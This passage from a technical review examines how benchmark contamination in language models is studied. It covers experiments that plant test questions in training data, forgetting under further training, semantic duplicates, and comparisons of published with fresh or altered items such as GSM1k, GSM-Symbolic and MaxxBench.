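where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, n is the number of examples and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. If the model needs only a few examples before it predicts well, the total stays small. *Bits That Count*, which applies the measure, finds that a single example can unlock much of a model's best performance when the skill is already there.

This measure helps distinguish a latent skill from a newly taught one, but a model can also learn a trick quickly. The three rules for the numerical set, for example, take only three lines to write. The new examples in the formula come from the same source as the training examples, so a rule that works only in that source lowers L just as a real skill would. The measure therefore can't replace test items on which the simple rules fail.

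One outside test is not enough either. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models from two families on one sentence-pair benchmark and tested them on seven others, including HANS. One model scored 86% on one of these and 50%, no better than guessing, on another. After controlling for each model's performance on the benchmark it was trained on, they found that a good result on one outside test sometimes went with a good result on another and sometimes with a bad one, depending on the model. Larger models were no more consistent.

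## Experiments that plant test questions in training data

Researchers who study contamination plant test questions in the training data, whereas the fine-tuning experiments kept their final test questions out of it. They compare the results with those of a model trained without the planted questions, or with scores on questions they did not plant. They therefore know which questions were in the training data and how the model scores on questions that were not, both of which an outsider using the mixture formula has to guess.

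### Reworded copies and forgotten ones

In 2023, developers mostly looked for contamination by searching their training data for strings that also appear in a test. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, asked whether a rewritten question could slip past such a search and still help the model. They had a language model rewrite the questions of three benchmarks until the search found no match. One school problem begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day", and its rewritten version begins "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day", with the same numbers and the same answer. They then fine-tuned open-weight models on the rewritten questions and tested them on the originals:

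| Benchmark | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | Llama 2 13B | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Llama 2 13B | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0% | 81.1% |

The "13B" stands for 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. When the training data contained the HumanEval solutions in the programming language C instead of Python, the score rose only to 48.2%, so the size of the gain depended on how closely the planted solutions matched the originals.

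The training data contained a rewritten version of every question in these tests. Without held-out questions, the experiment can't show whether the models learned particular answers or improved at the task.

The models also trained on the rewritten MMLU questions 16 times, whereas in pretraining a leaked question is a few lines among billions. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured how the number of copies affects accuracy in pretraining. They inserted multiple-choice questions from seven benchmarks at random places in web text, between 4 and 144 times each, and held out 10,000 others. A model with 774 million parameters correctly answered 49% of the held-out questions, 65% of those inserted four times, 81% of those inserted 12 times and 96% of those inserted 144 times. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies.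 With seven billion tokens of training text, four copies raised accuracy by 5 points for a model with 124 million parameters and by 20 points for one with 1.6 billion.

The 774-million model had trained on 20 tokens per parameter, known as the "Chinchilla" amount after the model that popularized it. Developers now train on far more. To see what the extra text does, Bordt and colleagues planted the questions early in the training of the smallest model and then continued with fresh text. By the time they had added five times the Chinchilla amount, the model had no advantage even on questions planted 144 times. They also planted four whole benchmarks, four times each, in a partly trained OLMo-7B, an earlier relative of Olmo 3. Its scores rose by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain disappeared over the next 13% of the remaining training. This forgetting seems to require new text, because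 when they repeated the same 100 million tokens, it stopped before the advantage reached zero.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. It multiplies the direct contribution of an update at step t₁ by

w = (1 − γλ) × (1 − γλ) × …, with one factor for each later step,

where γ is the learning rate at that step and λ is the strength of the decay. If every factor is 0.9999, about 37% of the contribution remains after 10,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 100,000. In their experiments, the models forgot faster than this product shrank. Bordt and colleagues therefore used it to estimate what much larger models have forgotten, and arrived at the first 40% of the training data for OLMo-7B and the first 10% for Llama 3 405B.

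They call this estimate a heuristic, because they couldn't afford to test forgetting in training runs of that size. They also note that early data can still affect the path that later training takes. The estimate gives little reason to expect a model to forget corner cases that developers add during fine-tuning, because fine-tuning comes last and less new text follows it.

### Up to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test

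Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, planted problems that require a written solution, whereas multiple-choice questions only require a model to rank a few short options. They used the test set of MATH, which contains 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, about 1.4 million tokens. They pretrained models in five sizes, from 34 to 344 million parameters, on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of this test set. They kept the total amount of text the same for each model size, so the copies replaced web text.

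With up to ten copies of the test questions in their training data, the models scored about as well as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to nearly the maximum.

The threshold of 100 copies won't apply to commercial models. At 20 training tokens per parameter, 100 copies made up about a fifth of the smallest model's training text and 2% of the largest model's. They would make up about 0.001% of the 15 trillion tokens that Llama 3 70B was reportedly trained on. Bordt and colleagues' results suggest that larger models need fewer copies but that more fresh text weakens the copies' effect, so it is hard to predict how many copies would produce the jump in a model of that size.

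Contamination affected the models' loss much earlier than their scores. Schaeffer and colleagues averaged the loss, which is low when the model gives the right text a high probability, over the tokens of each reference solution. For each number of copies, they fitted the curve

loss = E + K × C^(−α),

where C is the amount of computation spent on training, K and α are fitted constants, and E is the level that the loss approaches as C grows without limit. E was 3.594 for uncontaminated models and 0.035 for models with 316 copies. Almost all the models with even a single copy already had a loss below 3.594. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that one copy of the test is worth more than infinite computation. That depends on extending a curve from five small models to infinity, and it concerns only the loss, since a single copy did nothing noticeable for the score.

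They then tested the models on two altered versions of the problems. One kept the numbers and changed the wording, and the other kept the wording and changed the numbers. In the results they list, which go up to 316 copies, accuracy on either version never exceeded 0.04%, even for models that solved nearly all the original problems.

This is strong evidence that the models had memorized text and had not learned mathematics. The result for reworded problems is especially striking because their answers stay the same, so a model that had connected each problem with its answer could still have given it. These models needed the original wording to reproduce the memorized solution. But the uncontaminated models also scored about 0%, so the experiment can't show how contamination would affect a model that can solve some of the problems without it.

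### Temperature and the length of the solution

The contaminated models' scores held steady up to a sampling temperature of about 0.56 and then fell quickly. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut scores by a factor of about two for lightly contaminated models and by a factor of up to 40 for heavily contaminated ones.

At higher temperatures, the model more often picks an unlikely token, which can take it off the memorized text. A model that can't do the mathematics then has no way to finish the solution. This is more likely to happen in longer solutions. If a model has a 99% chance of continuing the memorized text correctly at each token, it completes a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution 2% of the time. In the largest model trained on 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100%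 on solutions of 400 tokens.

In practice the probability isn't the same at each token. If L_t is the loss on token t, then

probability of reproducing all T tokens = exp(−(L₁ + L₂ + … + L_T)).

Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss usually falls along the solution, because each correct token makes the next one easier to predict. In heavily contaminated models, the loss at token t is roughly proportional to t^(−α). If α is above 1, the total loss stays below a fixed limit however long the solution is, and the model can recite very long texts. If α is 1 or less, the total keeps growing with length, and recitation eventually breaks down. By their approximation, sampling at temperature τ replaces α with α/τ, so raising the temperature can move a model from the first case to the second.

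They call high-temperature sampling a "truth serum" and suggest using it to detect contamination, which seems premature. Their models had no mathematical skill, whereas a capable model might fail to reproduce the memorized text at a high temperature and still solve the problem. A capable model that has memorized nothing may also make more mistakes at a high temperature.

### What later training does to the planted questions

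Schaeffer and colleagues trained some of the models on up to 16 times the usual amount of text without adding copies of the test. The extra text lowered the loss on MATH in models trained on few copies and raised it in models trained on many. This fits Bordt and colleagues' result, although the cause may differ. The extra text diluted the copies in the training mixture, whereas Bordt and colleagues placed all the planted questions before the fresh text, so their design shows actual forgetting.

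The evidence on fine-tuning is contradictory. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate training problems. This lowered the loss on the test problems in models that had trained on fewer than ten copies of them, made no difference at ten copies, and raised the loss above ten. Loss on versions of the problems with different numbers fell in 14 of 17 cases, so the models seem to have learned a little mathematics while losing the solutions they had memorized.

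In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit (2026) found that the advantage from planted mathematics and programming questions shrank, in some cases almost to nothing, over 25 billion tokens of further pretraining, but reappeared after fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on clean data. Fine-tuning raised scores only on the contaminated benchmarks, while reinforcement learning also raised them on similar uncontaminated ones. Both patterns were stronger in larger models.

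Bordt and colleagues measured forgetting before any fine-tuning. A model that no longer does better on the planted questions may still retain something from them that later training can bring out.

Schaeffer and colleagues point out that Kocyigit planted the questions while continuing to pretrain an existing model, whereas they trained from scratch. The different measures may also explain some of the disagreement, since a model that solves a problem in its own words can answer correctly even as its loss on the reference solution rises. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

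The amount of fine-tuning also matters, at least in older programming models. *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (2025) reports that extensive fine-tuning removed the effect of planted question-and-answer pairs in GPT-2-type models. Scores stayed inflated when the models had no fine-tuning, or were fine-tuned on 500 examples for fewer than five passes.

### Semantic duplicates and the unseen half of a benchmark

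Spiesberger and colleagues first looked for contamination already present in Olmo 3's training data. They converted all of the model's fine-tuning data and 1% of its pretraining data into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar content close together. For each test item, they had a language model judge whether any of the closest texts was a semantic duplicate. They found at least one duplicate for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a collection of competitive programming tasks, and for every task in MBPP. String searches catch very few of these duplicates.

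The true share for CodeForces is probably higher, because they searched only a sample of the pretraining data and the judge missed some duplicates. But their definition of a duplicate is broad. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs, the two problems are different but can be solved with the same algorithm, and only 15% of the pairs match nearly word for word. One MBPP task asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any part of a string. Its duplicate asks for the largest sum of neighbouring numbers in a list. Many teachers would consider the second exercise ordinary preparation for the first.

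To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half of a benchmark and tested it on the original items of both halves. Their clearest results come from the murder mysteries in MuSR, in which the model reads a long story and picks one of two suspects. Each story was generated from a tree of facts, so they could make semantic duplicates by writing a new story from the same tree, sometimes after changing facts that don't affect the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a step-by-step solution for each training example. They also tested the model on a related benchmark for each of the three they used: TrueDetective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP.

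| Training data | Trained half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR: none | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR: exact duplicates | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR: semantic duplicates | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic: none | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic: exact duplicates | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic: semantic duplicates (reworded) | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| MBPP: none | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
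| MBPP: exact duplicates | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP: semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

The model gained over 20 points on both halves of MuSR. It did no better on stories whose duplicates it had trained on than on the others, so it must have learned something about MuSR stories in general. Yang and colleagues could not have detected this because they had no unseen half.

It is less clear what the model learned. Fine-tuning on the texts in Olmo 3's data whose embeddings were closest to MuSR brought almost no gain, and Spiesberger and colleagues take this to mean that a similar topic isn't enough. But the search had found nothing resembling a MuSR problem in that data, so even the closest texts were quite different. A stricter comparison would use new mysteries from the same generator, with no duplicates of test items. If those helped just as much, the gain would come from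 practice with the format rather than from duplication. Part of the gain also comes from the written solutions. In a shorter run, exact duplicates raised the score to 87.1% with solutions by Claude Opus 4.5 but only to 82.5% with solutions by the weaker GPT-4.1 mini.

Spiesberger and colleagues describe the pattern as shallow generalization because the gains reached the unseen half but mostly not the related benchmarks. The claim about related benchmarks has much weaker support than the claim about the unseen half. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show improvement. ARC-Challenge has science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. HumanEval is the best of the three comparisons because it tests nearly the same skill as MBPP and the model scored far above the bottom of the scale. Semantic duplicates of MBPP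 raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that their controls are imperfect and call the flat scores weak evidence against transfer.

Another problem with the ZebraLogic results is that Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the benchmark, so many of the "unseen" puzzles weren't new to it.

### Gains at a more realistic rate

A training set made up entirely of duplicates is unrealistic. From their search, Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that each MBPP task has roughly four semantic duplicates in every 10,000 training examples. They applied this rate to MuSR by mixing four duplicates of each of 125 stories into a set of 10,000 examples. They trained three base models on this mixture, on a clean set and on a set with exact duplicates. These are the scores on the unseen half after ten passes:

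| Model | Clean data | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates added 10 to 11 points in all three models. The evidence for Olmo 3 is weaker than it looks in the table. The contaminated model had no advantage after five passes, and part of the later gap came from the clean model's drop from 57.4% to 51.0%, which is about the score expected from guessing between two suspects.

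Calling the rate "realistic" is also generous. It comes from short, elementary programming tasks, which many tutorials and exercise collections cover, while Olmo 3's data contained no natural duplicates of MuSR. Spiesberger and colleagues duplicated 125 stories at once, so 5% of the training examples were MuSR mysteries. Four duplicates of a single corner case in 10,000 examples would give a model much less training on that type of problem.

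### Secret answers for half of the tasks

In these experiments, a model could also get better at the task itself, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of knowing an answer. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks whose answers nobody can work out. A typical task is to return all records whose value is at least 3, 5, 7 or 9, without saying which threshold is correct. The task comes with an identifying key, and a private list assigns one of the four thresholds to that key. A model that hasn't seen the list can only guess. A program inserts the model's choice into finished code and runs the code on hidden data. Singh kept only tasks for which exactly one of the four thresholds gives the right results throughout.

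Singh wrote 2,048 families of such tasks, half in Python and half in the database language SQL. Each family contains one task in three versions. For each model and language, Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to a model whose own parameters stay fixed. Adapter A trained on the secret answers for half of the families and adapter B on those for the other half. Both then took the whole test. The estimate is

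effect = average over all families of (accuracy with the adapter that trained on the answer − accuracy with the other adapter).

Each family is compared with itself, so a difference in difficulty between the two halves can't produce the effect. Both adapters also had equal amounts of training on similar material, which cancels out any general benefit or harm from fine-tuning. These are the results, with gains in percentage points:

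| Model and language | Without the answer | With the answer | Gain | Gain after rewording | Gain after renaming fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

All the gains are clearly above zero, but they are modest given that each answer appeared 64 times in the training data, in two formats. The largest gain is what we would expect if a model remembered 14% of the answers and guessed the rest.

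Singh's design establishes the cause of the gain better than the other experiments do, but the size of the gain is weak evidence of what would happen on real benchmarks. Singh applied the adapters at between 28% and 44% of their full strength, and other settings could have produced other gains. Each adapter also comes from a single training run, so the results don't show how much the gain varies between runs. The tasks measure only recall, because no skill can help with them.

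### Why rewording removed the gains in only one study

Contaminated models lost their whole advantage on Schaeffer and colleagues' reworded problems. In the other two studies, the gain survived a change of wording. The experiments differ in nearly every respect:

| | Schaeffer and colleagues | Spiesberger and colleagues | Singh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 34 to 344 million | 7 to 9 billion | 7 and 31 billion |
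| Stage of training | Pretraining from scratch | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning |
| Planted material | Exact problems and solutions | Exact or semantic duplicates with solutions by a stronger model | The secret answer for each key |
| Test | Reworded or renumbered problems | Original items of both halves | Reworded tasks with the same key |
| Score without contamination | About 0% | 37% to 66% | 25%, the same as guessing |
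| Required answer | A full written solution | A choice, a completed puzzle or a program | One of four values |

Schaeffer and colleagues planted the original questions in the training data and reworded the test, while Spiesberger and colleagues, like Yang and colleagues before them, planted reworded versions and tested on the originals. Training on several versions of a question may teach a model to ignore the wording, but repeating a single version many times does not encourage this.

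Spiesberger and colleagues planted both exact and semantic duplicates, so their results partly test this idea. On MBPP, exact duplicates helped mostly with the trained half, while semantic duplicates helped both halves about equally. On MuSR and in the Qwen models, exact duplicates carried over to unseen items about as well as semantic ones, so variety in the training data can't be the whole explanation.

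Forgetting can't explain the difference either. Schaeffer and colleagues' models still solved the original problems, so they had retained the planted text.

Model size is a plausible explanation, but none of the three studies tested it. A model with billions of parameters may recognize a reworded question that a very small one would miss. Schaeffer and colleagues saw no change between 34 and 344 million parameters, but the models in the other two studies were far larger. Leaked questions did lead to broader gains in Kocyigit's larger models, but only after reinforcement learning.

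A small model can make some connection between a question and its paraphrase. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) planted 200 reading questions, four times each, in the training data of a model with 160 million parameters, then compared its behaviour on those questions and on 200 held-out ones. Exact copies left the strongest trace, paraphrases a weaker one and copies with shuffled words the weakest. Planting only the answers also seemed to leave a trace, but this was drift that also occurred in the clean comparison models. These results are compatible with the scores of zero on reworded MATH problems, because a model can show a detectable trace of a question without being able to answer it.

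They also suggest that the result depends on the measure. A weak memory of a problem could be enough to tip a choice between four values, as in Singh's test, but not to write out a whole solution of hundreds of tokens, as Schaeffer and colleagues' test required. The experiments on solution length support this account. So does Singh's largest gain, which came at a temperature of 1.8, since a short answer gives the model few chances to go wrong. Offering Schaeffer and colleagues' models four possible answers to each reworded problem would test this directly.

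The design of Singh's study explains most of the result. The rewording leaves the key unchanged, so a model can use it to look up the answer and ignore the rest of the task. The surrounding text had some influence, since renaming the fields cut the gain by about half or more in two of the four cases. But if Singh had also changed the key, no model could have done better than guessing.

Viral corner cases may contain something like a key. Most rewordings of the car-wash question still mention a car and a car wash, and a model could learn to answer "drive" whenever the two appear together. This is conjecture, but if it is right, a correct answer to a lightly reworded question is only weak evidence against contamination. Li and colleagues' gift-card version is a better check because it keeps the car wash but reverses the answer.

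## Comparisons of published questions with fresh or altered ones

Outsiders can't plant questions in a commercial model's training data, but they can test the model on a benchmark's published items and on new items of the same kind, and compare the scores. The new items may be fresh ones, written from scratch in the style of the originals, or altered ones, such as the gift-card version of the car-wash question. A lower score on the new items can have causes other than memorization of the old ones, though readers often take it as proof of memorization.

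### Splitting a drop into its causes

A model can score lower on new items than on published ones because contamination raised its score on the published items, or because the new items are harder. *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding* (2025) reports that putting two questions into one prompt, or adding more answer options, predictably lowers the scores of capable models, and recommends this as a way to make old benchmarks difficult again.

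The third cause is sensitivity to change. A model that has learned a common pattern may answer wrongly when a question departs from it, even if the model never trained on that test item and a person would find the new version just as easy. ChatGPT's old mistake with the steel and feathers is an example.

Two comparisons help to separate the causes. People can take both sets, and so can a clean model, meaning one whose training data all date from before the benchmark came out. Suppose these are the results:

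| | Published items | New items | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 88% | 4 points |
| Clean model | 70% | 63% | 7 points |
| Model under test | 90% | 78% | 12 points |

People lose 4 points, so the new items are harder by about that much. The clean model can't remember the published items but still loses 7 points, which leaves 3 for sensitivity to change. The model under test loses 5 points more than the clean model, and those 5 are the estimate for contamination:

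12 = 4 (harder items) + 3 (sensitivity) + 5 (contamination).

This subtraction assumes that a harder item lowers every score by the same number of points, which is doubtful for models of such different strength. An alternative is to use odds, the ratio of right to wrong answers. The clean model's odds fall from 70:30 to 63:37, or by 27%. The same proportional fall would lower the score of the model under test from 90% to about 87%, so contamination would account for almost 9 of the 12 points. The three rows of scores aren't enough to determine which calculation is better. People and models also find different things hard, and clean models tend to be much weaker than the ones worth testing.

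The comparison can also miss contamination. In Singh's experiment with secret answers, the gain remained after the wording changed, because the identifying key stayed the same. Spiesberger and colleagues' models gained as much on the unseen half of MuSR as on the half they had trained on, so their scores would probably not have dropped on fresh stories of the same kind.

### The rebuilt image tests

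In the best-known early comparison, in 2019, Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image classification benchmarks that researchers had used for years to compare models. Existing models scored lower on the new images, but their ranking stayed largely the same.

The models scored lower on the new images but kept nearly the same ranking, which counts against strong claims of overfitting through repeated use of a test set. If much of the progress on the old images had come from such overfitting, the leading models should have lost their advantage on the new ones. The drop looks more like the effect of somewhat harder images. But the ranking alone doesn't rule out a milder form of overfitting that inflated every model's score by a similar amount.

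The result also provides little evidence about leaked questions, because these classifiers learned from fixed collections of labelled images. A language model's training text, by contrast, can contain the test and its answers.

### GSM1k

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, followed the image study's approach and built GSM1k, a replica of the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. They showed annotators three GSM8K problems and asked them to write new ones that take the same number of steps, without help from a language model. One new problem is to find the price at which Lee must sell six shares, bought at $40 each, to make $24. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers dropped any problem for which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375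 passed all the checks. The researchers removed another 170 so that the answers would match GSM8K's in size, leaving 1,205.

They tested in several ways whether the new problems were as hard as the old ones. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, and 4.36 GSM1k problems in the same amount of time. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate GSM8K's publication, did about equally well on both sets.

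None of these checks is precise enough to exclude a difference in difficulty of a few points. Fourteen people are a small sample, and the number of problems they finish in 15 minutes mostly measures speed. The two old models are weak and probably solved few problems in either set, so a difference would hardly have affected their scores. The strong models of 2024 provide better evidence. Some of them, especially the Claude family, scored slightly higher on GSM1k than on GSM8K, so the new problems can't have been much harder for models in general.

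Scores fell by up to 8% from GSM8k to GSM1k. Nearly all versions of the Phi and Mistral models scored lower on GSM1k, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop. Even the models whose scores fell could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6% but still got more than half of GSM1k right, about as many as a Llama 2 model with over 25 times as many parameters.

The leading models' scores did not drop, perhaps either because their developers filtered the training data more carefully or because the models had become good enough at school mathematics that remembering an answer no longer helped. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the data for that model alone. The mixture formula also supports this explanation, since contamination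 adds little to the score of a model that would get most items right anyway. A strong model could therefore have trained on all of GSM8K and still show almost no drop.

Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first but committed to publishing it by June 2025. Once it is public, it can enter training data as GSM8K did.

### GSM-Symbolic

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) used a program to alter existing problems, which is faster than writing new ones by hand. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. They then tested 25 models on the resulting 50 sets of 100 questions.

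For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions lay in the upper part of the range of scores on the altered sets. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B and larger for Gemma 2 9B and several Phi models. Changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers. Scores also varied between altered sets, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation for the drops. They also hypothesized that current language models can't reason logically and instead imitate solution steps from their training data.

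The variation between sets is weaker evidence for this than it seems. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right and takes 50 sets of 100 questions, its best score will typically be about 18 points above its worst by luck alone. Differences of 12 or 15 points are no larger than that. The model also fails different templates in different sets, as we would expect of any model that makes some mistakes.

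Criticism came quickly. Within weeks, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations*, called for more careful analysis in areas that lack precise definitions, such as "reasoning". The most detailed reanalysis is by Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, who reran 20 of the open-weight models. Questions from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, so 5,000 altered questions carry much less information than 5,000 unrelated ones. Długosz and colleagues allowed for this with the equation

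log-odds of a right answer = a + b × (1 if altered, 0 if original),

where a is different for each template and absorbs its difficulty, and b is the effect of the alteration. To see how uncertain b is, they drew the 100 templates at random, with repeats, and refitted the equation, 2,000 times for each model.

The drop was statistically significant in eight of the 20 models. With the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one such result, so at least some of the drops are probably real. The other 12 models may have smaller drops that the test can't detect, because it compares the altered questions with only 100 originals.

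Długosz and colleagues then examined whether the numbers in the questions could explain the effect of the alteration. Mirzadeh and colleagues had chosen number ranges close to GSM8K's so that the test would measure reasoning and not arithmetic, but the altered questions contain larger numbers on the whole. The share of numbers below a given size differs between the two sets by up to 12 percentage points. Długosz and colleagues measured the load of each question by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. A question with the numbers 5 and 20 has a load of 0.7 + 1.3 = 2, and one with 50 and 200 has a load of 4. When they added this load to the equation, the effect of the alteration was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

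They also changed the prompt, which contains eight solved examples. In two versions they reworded the example solutions, and in two others they had the model write a short Python function so that the computer did the arithmetic. Five of the eight models no longer had a significant drop in any of the four versions. Phi-2 still had a significant drop with both reworded prompts but not when it wrote code, which suggests that arithmetic was its problem.

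Larger numbers in the altered questions could also help explain why the scores of 21 of the 25 models shifted in the same direction. All the models were tested on the same 100 original questions, so anything that made the altered versions slightly harder would have lowered nearly every score. The 21 shifts are therefore not 21 separate pieces of evidence for memorization.

### Irrelevant details

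The most widely repeated GSM-Symbolic result comes from a different alteration, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues added a sentence that seems relevant to a problem but doesn't affect the answer. Scores fell by up to 65%. GPT-4o's score dropped from 94.9% to 63.0%, according to *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a blog post about an attempt to repeat the test in March 2026.

The original questions with irrelevant details were not available, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for the post, 945 of which were usable. GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did much worse on these than on the unaltered questions, with drops similar to those in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the added sentences truly irrelevant. On the questions with those sentences, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, which was not statistically significant.

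Some of the rejected sentences are ambiguous. One says that three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", and most people would adjust the score. A model that does the same has read the question reasonably, and its "wrong" answer comes from a faulty test item.

Other decisions are harder to defend. The filter kept a sentence about unpaid days off in an earlier month but rejected one about last month's sale price, although both concern a period the question isn't about. Claude Opus 4.6, used as a second judge, often disagreed with GPT-5.5, keeping 36% of the sentences while GPT-5.5 kept 12%. A language model may also tend to call a sentence ambiguous when it is the kind that misleads language models, and the filter would then remove the cases the test was meant to find. Having people answer the questions would be a better check. The remaining set has only 117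 questions, so a score of around 95% has a margin of error of about 4 points, and a modest drop could go unnoticed.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* concludes that the 2024 findings no longer describe the leading models. But in its own data, the version of GPT-4o that was current in 2024 also had no clear drop on the filtered questions with irrelevant details. If the filter is sound, this suggests that much of the original drop on such questions came from faults in the questions, not from a weakness that newer models have overcome.

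### MaxxBench

School mathematics is now too easy to reveal much about the strongest models, so more recent comparisons use programming tasks for agents, which are models that edit and run code on their own over many steps. DeepSWE is a benchmark of 113 such tasks. Its makers wrote the tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the public projects involved. The research institute Epoch AI notes that this limits contamination. The tasks can still leak once they are published.

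In October 2026 Gavin Lo and Justin Lo introduced MaxxBench, which alters 89 of the DeepSWE tasks. They changed the requirements or the starting code, for example by demanding lowercase filenames, and updated the reference solutions and tests to match. Many agents scored much lower on the altered tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison in November with two models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

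Each score averages four attempts per task on the originals and two on the altered versions. The margin of error for each drop is roughly 8 to 13 points, depending on how often attempts at the same task agree. A task-by-task comparison would probably narrow it. The drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points are therefore unlikely to be pure luck, but their true size is uncertain.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* takes the drops as a sign that the models may be overfitted to the benchmark. The evidence for this would be stronger if the altered tasks were known to be as hard as the originals, since a new requirement gives an agent one more thing to get wrong. If each altered task were the original plus one extra condition, and an agent that could solve the original also met the condition 82% of the time, DeepSeek's score would fall from 75.8% to about 62% without any contamination. Kimi's drop would require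 a rate of 81%. The two models lost almost the same proportion of their successes, which fits a shared cause such as extra difficulty, but it would also fit if the two developers had optimized for DeepSWE to a similar degree.

Neither of the two models provides a clean comparison. Researchers could get a baseline by making the same kinds of changes to private tasks that no developer has seen. Scores there could drop only because the changes made the tasks harder or because models are sensitive to change, so researchers could subtract that drop from the one on DeepSWE. Programmers could also attempt the original and altered versions, although that would be expensive for tasks this long.

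The cause may not matter much to someone choosing a coding agent. Real projects have their own rules about filenames, and an agent that fails to follow them on one task in six is less useful than its published score implies.

### Drops without leaked items, and leaked items without a drop

A drop on comparable new items shows that the published score doesn't fully carry over to them. Whether the published items were in the training data is a separate question, and Zhang and colleagues' results include cases where a model showed a drop or had seen the items in training, but not both.

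The GSM1k study measured the probability each model assigns to the text of GSM8K's test problems, on the assumption that a model assigns a higher probability to text it has trained on. Models that assigned the text a higher probability also tended to have larger drops in accuracy from GSM8K to GSM1k, but the rank correlation was only 0.36, where 1 would be a perfect match. Mixtral-8x22B and its fine-tuned version had similar drops, even though one assigned the test problems the lowest probability of all the models and the other the highest.

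Math-Shepherd, a version of Mistral trained further on mathematics, had one of the largest drops, but it assigned the test problems relatively low probability. Its developers had used synthetic data to train a second model that grades each step of a solution. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training with this grader exposed Math-Shepherd to GSM8K's lines of reasoning, even if the problems themselves never appeared in the data. They also note that developers can cause a drop by collecting training problems that resemble a benchmark, or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it.

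The Llemma models, by contrast, assigned high probability to the test problems, but their scores barely dropped. Their developers published the training data and reported that it contains a very small number of GSM8K problems.

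## Audits of released models and their training data

A model can score lower on new test items for many reasons, so some researchers look for more direct signs that a released model was trained on a test. They check whether the model reproduces parts of the test that weren't in the prompt. This is better evidence of exposure than a lower score on new items, but it usually doesn't show how the text got into the training data or how much it raised the model's score.

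### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

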